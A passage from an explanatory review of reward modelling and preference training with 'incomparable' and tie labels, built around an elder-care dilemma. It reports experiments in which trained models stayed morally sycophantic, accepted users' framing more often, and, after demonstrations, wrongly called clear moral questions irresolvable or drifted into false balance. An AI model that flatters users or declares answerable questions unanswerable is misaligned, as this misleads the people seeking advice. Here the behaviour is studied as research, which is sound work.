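Incomparability depends on the distance between x and y. If A is much safer but much worse for independence, the distance is large. If the two answers differ by the same amount on both values, the distance is zero. With more than two values, the model uses the spread of the differences around their average, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared deviations.

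The other parameters describe the annotator. A higher α makes her readier to call two answers equal. A higher β makes her readier to call any pair incomparable, whatever the conflict, so annotators who use the label as an easy way out would tend to raise it. γ sets how strongly a conflict increases the chance of that label. (This β has nothing to do with the β that limits how far training moves a language model.)

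Drago and colleagues require a model of this kind to meet four conditions. "A preferred" must be the most likely label when A is far better on every value, and "B preferred" when B is. "Equal" must be the most likely label when the answers match on every value, and "incomparable" when each answer is far better on at least one value. With two values, their formula meets all four conditions whenever α and γ are positive and β is zero or negative.

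The familiar models are special cases. With one value and no "incomparable" outcome, the formula becomes Davidson's. Removing ties as well leaves ordinary Bradley-Terry.

Studies of consumer choice give the approach some support. Drago and colleagues cite Tversky and Shafir (1992), who showed that people are more likely to put off a decision when the options conflict more. But they also cite Dhar (1997), who found that people put off decisions more when the options are similarly attractive. Drago and colleagues liken conflict to incomparability and similar attractiveness to indifference.

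### A worked example

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0 and γ is 1, and A is 2 points better than B on safety and 2 points worse on independence. The differences are (2, −2), so their sum is zero and both preference labels score 0. "Equal" scores 0.5, and "incomparable" scores 4/√2, or about 2.83.

Raising e to these scores gives 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.92, which add up to 20.57. The chance of "incomparable" is 16.92/20.57, or 82%.

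Two wordings of the same advice have differences of (0, 0). "Incomparable" then scores 0, so the four results are 1, 1, 1.65 and 1. "Equal" is the most likely label, with a probability of 1.65/4.65, or 35%.

The small improvement test adds 1.5 points to the first answer on each value. The table gives the chance of each label before and after, rounded to the nearest percentage point. The last column shows the chance that the first answer wins under a Bradley-Terry model that uses the sum of the two differences.

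| Differences | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal | Incomparable | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% | 50% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% | 50% |
| (3.5, −0.5) | 19% | 1% | 7% | 73% | 95% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 61% | 3% | 22% | 14% | 95% |

Bradley-Terry gives the same result for the conflicting pair as for the equal pair, both before and after the improvement. The four-outcome model distinguishes them. After the improvement, "incomparable" is still the most likely label for the conflicting pair, while the equal pair now has a clear preference.

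Adding m points on each value raises the first answer's preference score by m and leaves the "incomparable" score unchanged. In this example, a preference for the first answer becomes the most likely label for the equal pair once m passes 0.5, and for the conflicting pair once m passes 2.83. A test like this can distinguish the two pairs only if m is between those thresholds, so the developer who writes it needs some idea of the scale on which annotators judge the answers.

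The model is also closer to Bradley-Terry than it may seem. Among annotators who name a winner, the odds are always e^(x + y), as if they had added the two values. After the improvement, 19% choose A+ and 1% choose B. If the developer removed the "incomparable" and "equal" options, the model would predict 95% for A+, whereas annotators who are torn and pick at random would still split evenly. The formula therefore represents an annotator who may decline to choose but otherwise applies a fixed exchange rate between safety and independence.

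When γ is 1, the model can favor "incomparable" even in one-sided comparisons. If A is 4 points better on safety and exactly as good on independence, A should win. But the preference score is 2 and the "incomparable" score is 2.83, so the model gives "incomparable" a 65% chance. This happens because the formula measures how far apart the two differences are, regardless of whether they have opposite signs.

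Drago and colleagues add a condition to prevent this. When one answer is at least as good as the other on every value and better on one, a preference for that answer must be more likely than the label "incomparable". With two values, this requires γ to be below about 0.707.

The condition is harder to meet with more values. With four, an answer might be better on three and worse on the fourth, all by the same amount. For "incomparable" to win when that amount is very large, γ must exceed 0.577. But for an answer that is better on one value and equal on the rest to win, γ must be below 0.577. No γ satisfies both requirements, and this is also true with more than four values. This seriously restricts the method for chatbot answers, which may differ in safety, independence, cost, honesty and many other values.

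### Training can stop at the wrong solution

A loss is convex if its graph curves upwards like a bowl, or at least never bends downwards. A search that keeps moving downhill then cannot get stuck in a valley above the lowest point. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the gap between two scores, but Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more values, no model meeting their four basic conditions has a loss that is convex in the value differences for every label.

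The worked example shows the problem. Along the line of differences from (−2, 2) through (0, 0) to (2, −2), the penalty for an "incomparable" label, −ln P, rises from 0.20 to 1.54 in the middle, then falls back to 0.20.

A different formula would not help. "Incomparable" must be the most likely of four labels at both far ends of the line, so its probability there exceeds a quarter and its penalty stays finite. A convex penalty that approaches a finite value at both ends must be constant, so the probability of "incomparable" must be constant too. A few more steps in the proof show the same for the two preference labels. The probability of "equal" would then also be constant, which is impossible because "equal" must be the most likely label in the middle of the line but not at the ends.

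The hump exists because an "incomparable" label does not record which answer is better on which value. For a single pair, (2, −2) and (−2, 2) fit the label equally well. But a reward model has to be consistent across thousands of related pairs, and a downhill search could settle on a solution that has the signs reversed for some of them.

For two values, Drago and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by solving a finite number of convex problems and keeping the best result. The number of problems grows at a manageable rate only if the number of input features is fixed and small. They leave the case of three values open.

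Losing convexity matters less for language models than it might seem. When a reward model is built from a neural network, the network itself makes the loss non-convex, even with ordinary Bradley-Terry labels. Developers train such models successfully without a guarantee of finding the best solution. But the theorem shows that "incomparable" labels add a new source of difficulty, even for models simple enough to have that guarantee with ordinary labels.

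### The error bound grows with the conflict

Drago and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned label probabilities can be from the true ones. They assume that the annotators follow the four-outcome formula and that each value's score is a weighted sum of known features. If training finds the best solution, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

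If training stops at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, the bound has a second term that more data does not reduce. This term is proportional to the share of comparisons that annotators would call incomparable, so the guarantee is weakest for the datasets that most need the new label.

A rough calculation shows that the bound guarantees little about large models. The formula leaves some constants unspecified, so this calculation sets them to 1, along with the limits on the sizes of the features and weights. With two values, γ at 0.5, a 10% share of incomparable pairs and 25 features, the second term is about 0.35. With 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a mid-sized language model, it is about 4.5. On the same scale, a model that ignored the answers and gave every label a 25% chance would have an error of at most 1.39. The true error may be far below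 the bound, but with 4,096 features the theorem does not rule out a useless model.

### What the labels leave undetermined

Even knowing the label probabilities exactly would not reveal all the scores. Drago and colleagues prove that, given sufficiently varied comparisons, the labels determine α, β and the sum of each pair's differences. Their result for the individual values is weaker.

With two values, there are two ambiguities. One is that swapping x and y does not change the formula, so the labels do not determine which value is safety and which is independence. A developer could probably work this out by reading a few answers.

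The other ambiguity is harder to remove. If the developer doubles the distance of x and y from their average and halves γ, every label keeps the same probability. For example, differences of (4, 0) with γ at 1 give the same predictions as differences of (6, −2) with γ at 0.5. Under the first description, moving the father into care makes him safer without reducing his independence, while under the second it makes him safer but less independent. The developer could not use "incomparable" labels to determine which description is right, however many they collected.

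The worked example, in which γ was above the 0.707 limit, can be fixed using the same ambiguity. Differences of (4, −4) with γ at 0.5 give the same percentages as (2, −2) with γ at 1, and 0.5 is below the limit.

With three or more values, infinitely many sets of value differences fit the same labels, even when γ is known. Suppose cost is the third value in the care question. Differences of (2, −2, 0) describe a conflict between safety and independence, with no difference in cost. Differences of about (1.15, 1.15, −2.31) describe an answer that is better for both safety and independence but much more expensive. The two sets have the same sum and the same spread, so the model predicts the same labels for both. Any reinterpretation has to apply consistently to every pair in the dataset, which rules out some mistakes, but the labels alone are not enough to identify which values are in conflict.

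The requirement that comparisons be "sufficiently varied" is also demanding. They must include at least k(k + 1)/2 different combinations of feature differences, where k is the number of features. That is 325 combinations for 25 features and about 8.4 million for 4,096. They must also include the same kind of difference at two sizes, so that the model can separate β from real conflict. If annotators use "incomparable" nearly as often for slight conflicts as for severe ones, β explains most of those labels.

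A policy (a rule for choosing what to do) that is best for the sum of the learned values is still best for the sum of the true ones. With two values, any policy that is best under some weighting of the learned values is also best under some weighting of the true ones. But if the developer sets γ too high, this method finds only the policies that weigh the two values fairly equally. With three values, the guarantee weakens as the weights become less equal, and Drago and colleagues describe their guarantees as vacuous beyond three.

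The sum of the scores does not show whether values conflict, because it is zero for both (2, −2) and (0, 0). If training uses only the sum as the reward, the language model receives the same signal for a serious conflict as for two wordings of the same advice. A developer who wants the model to represent conflict has to keep the separate scores available when the system chooses or explains an answer.

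More informative labels would remove much of the ambiguity. Drago and colleagues discuss methods that tell the expert how to weigh the values before each comparison, which they say supplies information their labels lack. They object that this gives the expert the harder task of applying a numerical weighting. Separate labels for safety and independence would also identify the values directly, and would complement "incomparable" labels, which show whether differences in those values prevent a ranking.

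### The grid-world demonstration

Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid. Its two goals are to reach the bottom-right cell and to reach the top row. The agent collects rewards at every step, so time spent at one goal is lost for the other, and many pairs of routes conflict. In some runs, it also has a third goal, to avoid obstacles.

A program compared 5,000 pairs of routes using the four-outcome formula. The reward model had 25 features, one for each cell, and Drago and colleagues fixed γ at its true value of 0.5. With two goals, the learned rewards, averaged over ten runs, closely matched the true ones. For the first goal, only the target cell had a high learned reward, and for the second, the learned rewards fell from the top row to the bottom.

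With three goals, the rewards became mixed. Part of the penalty for approaching obstacles appeared in the scores for the other two goals, and the top-row goal gained a reward at the target cell. This matches the theorem's prediction that labels do not separate three values.

The simulation is a fair illustration of these results but a weak test of the method. The program that produced the labels used the same formula that the reward model was trained to fit, and the model was given γ in advance. Human annotators might not follow that formula at all. The simulation also used no chatbot answers, and the number of values was known, as the theory requires.

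A first test on people could be much simpler than training a chatbot. A developer could write pairs of answers with small, medium and large conflicts, collect the four labels, and check whether people choose "incomparable" more often for larger conflicts, as the formula predicts. The developer could then run the small improvement test in both directions to see whether the formula predicts new labels better than Davidson's does.

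### Several reward models that must agree

Wang instead suggests giving an AI agent several reward models, each with its own acceptable set of weights. The agent would prefer one option to another only if every model scored it higher, be indifferent if every model scored the two equally, and treat the choice as hard if the models' rankings differed. He bases this on Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of permissible orderings, with each reward model representing one ordering.

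For example, in the invented scores from earlier, answer A has 8 for safety and 2 for independence, and answer B has 2 and 8. Three reward models put weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on safety. The table shows A's lead over B under each model.

| Comparison | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | Incomparable |
| A with 0.5 added to each value, and B | −0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | Incomparable |
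| A with 1.5 added to each value, and B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | First preferred |
| A and a reworded copy of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| A with 0.5 added to each value, and the copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | First preferred |

An improvement of half a point breaks the tie between A and its copy but does not settle the choice between A and B, so the method passes the small improvement test. A large enough improvement does settle it, which is also correct.

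Equality is harder to represent. Two models with different weights can both call a pair equal only if the answers match on each value. So a person who is indifferent between a little more safety and a little more independence would appear to face a hard choice. Reward models also produce scores with many decimal places, so two scores would almost never be exactly equal. The developer would have to decide how small a gap counts as equal.

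Wang expects the method to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model, and does not test whether it is feasible. If the models are weighted sums, the method can require little extra computation, because one model can score each value once and the agent can then apply as many sets of weights as it needs. Obtaining accurate scores for each value and a defensible range of weights is harder.

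With two values, this method and the four-outcome model draw the same boundary. If the weight on safety can range from 0.5 − h to 0.5 + h, the reward models disagree when |x + y|/2 < h · |x − y|. In the formula of Drago and colleagues with β = 0, "incomparable" is likelier than either preference when |x + y|/2 < γ · |x − y|/√2. The two conditions are identical if h = γ/√2.

γ can therefore be read as a measure of the width of the range of reasonable weights. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to a γ of about 0.14. The limit of 0.707 corresponds to a range from 0 to 1, which covers every way of dividing the weight. A γ of 1 would require weights from −0.21 to 1.21. Some of those weights count extra safety or extra independence as bad, which is why the worked example could treat a one-sided improvement as a conflict.

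Because annotators' "incomparable" labels do not determine γ, they also do not determine the width of the range of reasonable weights in Wang's proposal. To learn the width, a developer would have to measure the differences on each value as well, or ask people directly which weightings they would accept.

### Disagreement or estimation error

Reward models can disagree because they have learned the wrong scores. If the 0.4 model scores B above A by mistake, the choice may have a clear answer that more data would reveal. The ensemble would then classify the choice as hard only because the developer had trained it on too few labels.

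A developer can test for this by training several copies of the model at each weight, using different random samples of the comparisons. If nearly all the copies at 0.4 favour B and nearly all the copies at 0.6 favour A, the weights are causing the disagreement. If copies with the same weight disagree, estimation error is a likely cause. The test should use the two ends of the range, because in this example the true gap at 0.5 is zero, so copies trained at that weight would split between A and B however much data they had.

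Suppose that after 1,000 comparisons the typical error in each gap is 0.6. The true gaps of −1.2 and 1.2 are twice that size, so most copies would get the direction right. With 100,000 comparisons, the error might fall to about 0.06. The weights would still disagree, because their disagreement does not come from a shortage of data.

Verdicts on borderline pairs are less reliable. If A gains 1.1 points on each value, it trails by 0.1 at a weight of 0.4. With a typical error of 0.6, about 43% of the copies would wrongly put A ahead, compared with about 5% if the error were 0.06. Until the error is that small, the developer should not treat the verdict on such a pair as either a preference or a conflict.

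Agreement among the copies does not prove that they are right. If annotators gave longer answers higher safety scores regardless of the advice in them, every copy would probably learn the same mistake, and random samples from the same data would not reveal it.

A deeper objection is that the disagreement may reflect uncertainty about the correct weights. Engineers already use robust optimisation to make decisions that hold up across a range of possible weights. Wang says that his ensemble differs because it uses a limited number of exact sets of weights instead of a continuous range, and because it assumes that no single set is correct, whereas robust optimisation assumes that one is correct but unknown.

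The first difference disappears when the scores are weighted sums. If the models at 0.4 and 0.6 both score A higher, so does every model between them. The two methods can therefore make the same calculations and produce the same verdicts, differing only in interpretation. More comparisons can show that the models have estimated the scores accurately, but not that 0.4 and 0.6 are both reasonable.

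The range may also be an artefact of how the developer measured it. Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 could come from annotators who each accept the whole range, from the hidden annotator types that Raheja and Pochhi warn about, or from noisy choices by people who all hold 0.5. Collecting more choices from the same people would reduce the noise, but to tell the first two explanations apart, the developer would have to ask each annotator about her own range.

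## Training experiments with contested comparisons

The formulas for "incomparable" labels describe what a reward model could learn from those labels, but not how a chatbot trained on them would answer the daughter. Researchers have run training experiments on contested comparisons, but with simpler treatments. They removed the comparisons, trained on them as ties, or kept every annotator's rating. Most of these experiments measure general answer quality, translation or toxicity. One, from Google DeepMind, tests the trained model on moral dilemmas, but the model was rewarded during training for good arguments, not for labeling conflicts correctly.

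### Removing the comparisons

Large developers often remove close comparisons. Chen and colleagues quote Meta's description of training Llama 3, its family of open models. Meta used DPO only on pairs where one answer was "better" or "significantly better" than the other, and discarded pairs of similar answers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*, tested more selective removal in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*. Each comparison in their datasets records which answer is better on a single value, such as honesty or helpfulness. A comparison counts as a conflict if the answer that wins on that value loses overall. By this definition, nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples contain a conflict.

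The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on datasets with different shares of conflicts. The table shows how often the model's answers were rated better than GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, after a correction for length. The model scored 14.0% before this training.

| Training data | 10% conflicts | 30% conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| A random 30% of them | 19.6% | 18.8% |
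| The 30% on which the values agree most | 26.1% | 24.7% |

Ordinary DPO does clearly worse when the data contains more conflicts, and selecting which comparisons to train on prevents most of the damage. Some of the damage comes from the amount of training. At the higher conflict level, a random 30% of the data gave better results than all of it, even though a random sample should contain the same share of conflicts. The choice of comparisons also matters, since the selected 30% beat the random 30% by about six points.

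The selection rule would discard the care question whichever value the annotator judged. It keeps the comparisons with the most negative preference divergence, which is the losing answer's total score on the other values minus the winning answer's. In the earlier example, answer A (the move) scores 8 for safety and 2 for independence, and answer B (staying at home) scores 2 and 8. If the label concerns safety, A wins, and the divergence is B's independence score minus A's, or 6. If the label concerns independence, B wins, and the divergence is A's safety score minus B's, which is also 6. A comparison in which one answer wins by 6 points on both values has a divergence of −6. In practice, the researchers estimate the missing scores with a small reward model for each value and rescale them before calculating the divergence.

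The opposite rule, training only on the comparisons with the highest divergence, made the model worse than it was before training. The same happened in a test on Taobao Live, Alibaba's shopping service. On a scale where 1 means parity with the starting model, the opposite rule scored 0.48 and the intended rule scored 1.43 with the same amount of data.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these conflicts mainly to poor data quality rather than real trade-offs between values. Their rule can't separate the two, because a careless label and an accurate label on a hard choice can have the same divergence. The experiment shows that contested comparisons do harm when a developer trains on them as ordinary wins, but not that they are useless. AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality, so it would probably miss any loss in how the model handles dilemmas.

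Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, also discard part of UltraFeedback, but their rule keeps pairs in which values conflict. For each pair, they calculate the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one on instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They assign the pair to the value with the largest lead, and drop it if the chosen answer leads on none. A pair whose chosen answer leads by 3 points on helpfulness but trails by 2 on honesty therefore stays in the data as an example of helpfulness.

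Such a pair even gets extra weight, which grows with the difference between its largest lead and its average lead on the other three values. That difference is 3.67 if the two answers are level on instruction-following and truthfulness, and zero if one answer leads by 3 on all four values. With the formula's strength constant set to 1 for illustration, the conflicting pair counts 4.67 times as much as the one-sided pair. The care question might still drop out, because GPT-4 could easily give both answers the same scores on these four values.

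Kim and Lee then train a separate add-on for each value, merge the four, and train the merged model briefly. With Llama-3.1-8B, the result averages 46.2 across five benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for ordinary DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averages 49.0, compared with 42.3. These figures compare whole pipelines, so they don't isolate the effect of the discarding, and the benchmarks don't test dilemmas. Training the add-ons separately stops one value's training from undoing another's, but merging them into one model means the developer still decides how much each value counts before any user asks a question.

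### Training on ties

Chen and colleagues, who built the two tie formulas into DPO, also tested whether tied pairs are worth keeping. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of online posts, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then used its scores to find the closest pair for each post. About 15% of the summary pairs became ties.

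Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse, which supports the usual practice of discarding them. DPO cannot represent a tie, so it treated one member of each pair as the winner. With either tie formula, models trained on the tied pairs as well performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model.

The tie-aware models also recognised ties better. Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of translations that they had kept out of training. With β, the constant that limits how far training moves the model, at 0.1, and with Rao and Kupper's formula deciding which pairs counted as ties, the results were:

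| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Tie-aware DPO, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The model trained only on clear pairs usually scored one translation in a tied pair well above the other. Its score gaps on tied pairs averaged close to zero, but their standard deviation was 13.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 13 means odds of about 440,000 to 1 in favour of one translation. Tie-aware training reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. A developer who discards close comparisons is therefore likely to get a model that still strongly favours one option in such pairs.

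The model got better at recognizing ties, but the share of clear pairs it mistook for ties roughly doubled, from 12.9% to 25.5%. In a dataset with far more clear pairs than ties, that could mean more mistakes overall.

A tie label also leaves in place any bias the model already had, though it prevents training from adding one. It sets the target gap at zero, which keeps the odds between the two answers where they started. If, before training, the language model was nine times as likely to urge the move as to urge respect for the father's wish, a perfectly learned tie keeps the odds at nine to one.

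Chen and colleagues built these ties from automatic scores because they knew of no large preference dataset in which annotators had marked ties. Some of the ties may have hidden a trade-off, since a fluent translation with a small error could get the same BLEURT score as an accurate but clumsy one.

### Keeping every rating

A developer can also train on all the ratings, including those that conflict. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared this with four ways of reducing the ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the answers that an open model without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, which produced 27,375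 ratings of 1,761 answers.

About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. Many answers also received mixed ratings across the five qualities. Of the answers people rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as biased. Ali and colleagues interpret this as people seeing good and bad qualities in the same answer, which an overall rating would hide.

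They then made five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' new answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. The middle column of the table illustrates each method with invented ratings.

| Method | Ratings of 1, 1 and 4 become | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 1 and 4 | −0.242 |
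| Average, then round | 2 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| First rater only | 1, if that rater came first | −0.146 |
| Full agreement only | Nothing | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings did nearly as well, even though a single rounded number doesn't show whether raters disagreed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting minority ratings influence the label rather than from preserving the disagreement.

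The amount of data may explain some of the other differences. If raters disagree about 85% of the answers, the full-agreement method keeps only about 260 of the 1,761. Ali and colleagues report equalising the amount of data when comparing demographic groups, but not when comparing these methods. The fairest comparison is between averaging and using the first rater, since both give one label per answer. Averaging did much better, so the other raters' opinions added useful information.

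Another of their experiments comes closer to a conflict between values. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but training on toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together reduced it by only 0.159, about a third less. The combined training improved emotional awareness by 0.084, almost exactly as much as training on emotional awareness alone.

None of this measures how a model handles a dilemma. A chatbot's answer to the daughter could contain nothing toxic and still ignore her father's wish to stay at home.

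### Dilemmas that pass a logic check

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on dilemmas and then tested its moral verdicts to see whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well.

The dilemmas come from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted 185 candidates and translated each into logical statements that give a premise describing the situation and two duties. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then tested whether the premise was compatible with each duty separately but not with both at once. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed.

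The check is useful because it excludes false dilemmas. Suppose the duties in the care question are to keep the father safe and to let him stay at home. The question passes if its premise is that he can't be both safe and at home. If the premise allowed for a live-in carer, the question would fail, because one arrangement could satisfy both duties.

But Z3 checks only the logical statements, not the story behind them, and the statements can be wrong. The sample dilemma in the instructions to Gemma-4 31B would fail. In the dilemma, a man steals bread for a starving child, and the duties are to feed the child and not to steal. The premise that he stole the bread contradicts the second duty.

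A question can also pass the check when its two options are comparable. If the father has fallen twenty times and left the gas on, he still can't be both safe and at home, so the question still passes, although most judges would now choose the move. As De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out, the statements present every duty as absolute and can't express that one outweighs the other.

### Training a model to argue about dilemmas

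The researchers combined each dilemma with five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory) to make 780 prompts. In each prompt, they told the model to resolve the dilemma strictly within one framework and recommend a course of action, which left it little room to answer that neither option was better.

Gemma-4 4B, the model being trained, wrote eight answers to each prompt and then compared every pair of its answers for the quality of their arguments. It judged each pair in both orders, making 56 judgements per prompt. If the verdict changed with the order (a presentation flip), the researchers counted the pair as a tie. They used Rao and Kupper's formula to turn the results into a score for each answer, subtracted a penalty for length, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

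The ties in this tournament are between arguments, not courses of action. Two Kantian answers that recommend the same thing can tie, so a tie is not a conflict label. Many of the flips may also reflect the judge's limited ability. In a check on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated, the 4B judge flipped on 35.1% of pairs when people barely preferred one argument and on 22.7% when their preference was strongest. For the 31B model, the figures were 16.6% and 2.6%. A flip by the small model is therefore poor evidence that a comparison is close, and even weaker evidence that values conflict.

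The 4B judge called an explicit tie on only 3.6% of pairs and the 31B judge on only 0.4%, so their indecision showed up almost entirely as flips. The judging prompt may be part of the reason. It told the judges to choose A or B if there was any meaningful difference, reserved "tie" for "genuine parity", and offered no "incomparable" option. A developer who uses model judges and counts only explicit ties would miss most of the comparisons that the judges can't settle.

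### Steadier verdicts without better judgement

The table compares the model before and after training. Its last two columns show results for the untrained model with four worked examples added to the prompt. The researchers either chose the examples to correct a particular weakness or drew them at random.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Selected demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
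|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation flips, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Ambiguity recognised, ambiguous dilemmas | 16.0% | 19.1% | 22.1% | 30.3% |
| Clear cases called irresolvable, out of 587 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 103 |
| Indirect answers to advice posts | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| User's framing accepted | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |

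The first three rows come from MoralChoice, a benchmark of moral scenarios. On its ambiguous dilemmas, training more than halved the number of flips, and the model recognised ambiguity slightly more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues take this increase in recognition as evidence that the model's greater steadiness did not come from ignoring moral conflict.

That holds for the dilemmas on which the model recognised ambiguity, but those are fewer than one in five. If it never both flipped and recognised ambiguity on the same dilemma, the share on which it did neither rose from about 70% to 74%. Those steady verdicts could mean that the model weighed both sides and settled on one, or that it suppressed the conflict. Flip rates can't distinguish the two, because a model that always urges the move never flips.

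The last three rows come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark built on 1,391 posts from people asking for advice. Its test for moral sycophancy presents the model with each side of a dispute. For example, the model counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a daughter who says her father should move, and then also agrees with the father when he says he should stay. Training had almost no effect on this kind of sycophancy, although it did make the model's answers more consistent when the order of the options changed.

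The model also became slightly more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem. The figures in the table come from the model's own assessment of its answers. A separate 31B judge flagged accepted framing far more often, in 54.3% of answers before training and 58.6% after, but both assessments show an increase.

Accuracy fell on a third benchmark, MORABLES, in which a model chooses the moral of a classical fable from five options. The trained model was right 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%. Because each fable has an accepted answer, this is the researchers' clearest evidence that judgement didn't improve, but it provides little evidence about choices with no correct ranking.

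The style of the answers also changed between the first and second pass through the training dilemmas. The model used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less. Of the features the researchers measured, "must" and "should" had the strongest link with reward. An answer about the father might use "though" to admit what he would lose by the move, so a model that drops such words may be losing the means to acknowledge the other side. But it also used "can", "may" and "might" more often, so it had not simply become dogmatic.

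De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the easiest premise, which is the one the user supplies. They ran two variations, one with invented dilemmas in place of literary ones and one that also applied the reward to the model's private reasoning. Both also reduced flips but produced more sycophancy than the main version. The source of the dilemmas therefore seems to matter less than what the training rewards.

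The experiment is also limited because it used one small model, trained each version once, and included no manual check of the trained model's arguments. It rewarded argument quality throughout. The results are good evidence that steadier verdicts are not necessarily better, but the experiment didn't test whether conflict labels would help.

### Clear cases called irresolvable

A model that learns to recognise dilemmas might also misclassify clear cases as dilemmas. MoralChoice can be used to check for this, because 587 of its scenarios have an answer that most people would accept. The model classified five of these as irresolvable before training and three after, a difference too small to be meaningful. The number rose to 32 with selected demonstrations and to 103 (17.5%) with random ones.

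The model declared dilemmas irresolvable more often, even though the demonstrations for MoralChoice came from other clear scenarios and so probably didn't train it to do this.

The random demonstrations are more worrying than the selected ones. They raised the recognition of ambiguous dilemmas by 14 percentage points, but they also raised false alarms on clear cases by nearly 17. The model became more likely to call any dilemma irresolvable, without getting better at telling which ones were. With selected demonstrations, recognition rose by 6 points and false alarms by almost 5.

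False alarms matter more when dilemmas are rare. Suppose that one question in ten is truly ambiguous, and that "recognised" and "called irresolvable" refer to the same kind of response. Out of 1,000 questions, the untrained model would call about 24 irresolvable, and about 16 of those (68%) would be truly ambiguous. With selected demonstrations, it would call 71 irresolvable, and about 31% of those would be ambiguous. With random demonstrations, it would call 188 irresolvable, and about 16% of those would be ambiguous.

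A developer who tested only ambiguous dilemmas would rank these three versions in exactly the wrong order. Measuring how often the model answers indirectly would not reveal the problem either. With demonstrations, the model gave almost no indirect answers to advice posts, although the demonstrations for those posts were different. A model can apparently give direct advice and still be too quick to declare a moral question unanswerable.

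### Predicted effects of "incomparable" labels

None of these experiments trained a language model on explicit "incomparable" labels and then measured how it handled dilemmas. They support predictions about such labels to varying degrees.

| Effect | Closest evidence | Status for "incomparable" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Better calibrated scores | Tie-aware DPO recognised far more tied translations | Predicted |
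| More hedging | Indirect answers fell, but the training rewarded argument quality | Predicted, if balanced answers win in training |
| False balance on clear cases | Demonstrations raised false alarms, and tie-aware DPO mistook more clear pairs for ties | Predicted, with related effects shown |

The label's effect depends on how it is used in training. The simplest method treats an incomparable pair as a tie. In the earlier example, where fitting the six-to-four vote made the model give answer A 98% of the time, a tie label would keep it at 50%. The model would then be better calibrated, in that it would no longer turn a divided vote into near certainty. But the daughter would see only one answer, which would recommend the move half the time and respecting her father's wish the other half, with no mention that the question was hard.

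The developer could change the model's responses by adding a third answer, C, that sets out both considerations and explains what would favor one over the other. Each pair marked incomparable would become two ordinary comparisons, with C preferred to A and C preferred to B. This should produce more hedging, and it needs no new formula. But it assumes that annotators would prefer C, which an "incomparable" label doesn't show. Someone who can't rank A and B may still find C evasive, so the developer would have to ask annotators whether they prefer it.

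This method carries the greatest risk of false balance. If annotators mark 500 of 10,000 pairs as incomparable, the developer gets 1,000 comparisons that the balanced answer wins. If balanced answers appear nowhere else in the data, a model can fit all 1,000 by always preferring balance, regardless of the facts of the case.

The developer can prevent this by adding comparisons that a balanced answer should lose. After twenty falls and a gas leak, for example, A should beat an answer that gives the father's safety and his wish equal weight. With 1,000 such comparisons, always preferring balance would be right only half the time, and the model would have to use the facts to do better. The extra comparisons should match the incomparable ones as closely as possible in topic, length and tone, so that the model can tell which answer should win only from the facts.

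## Behavioural tests of how models handle dilemmas

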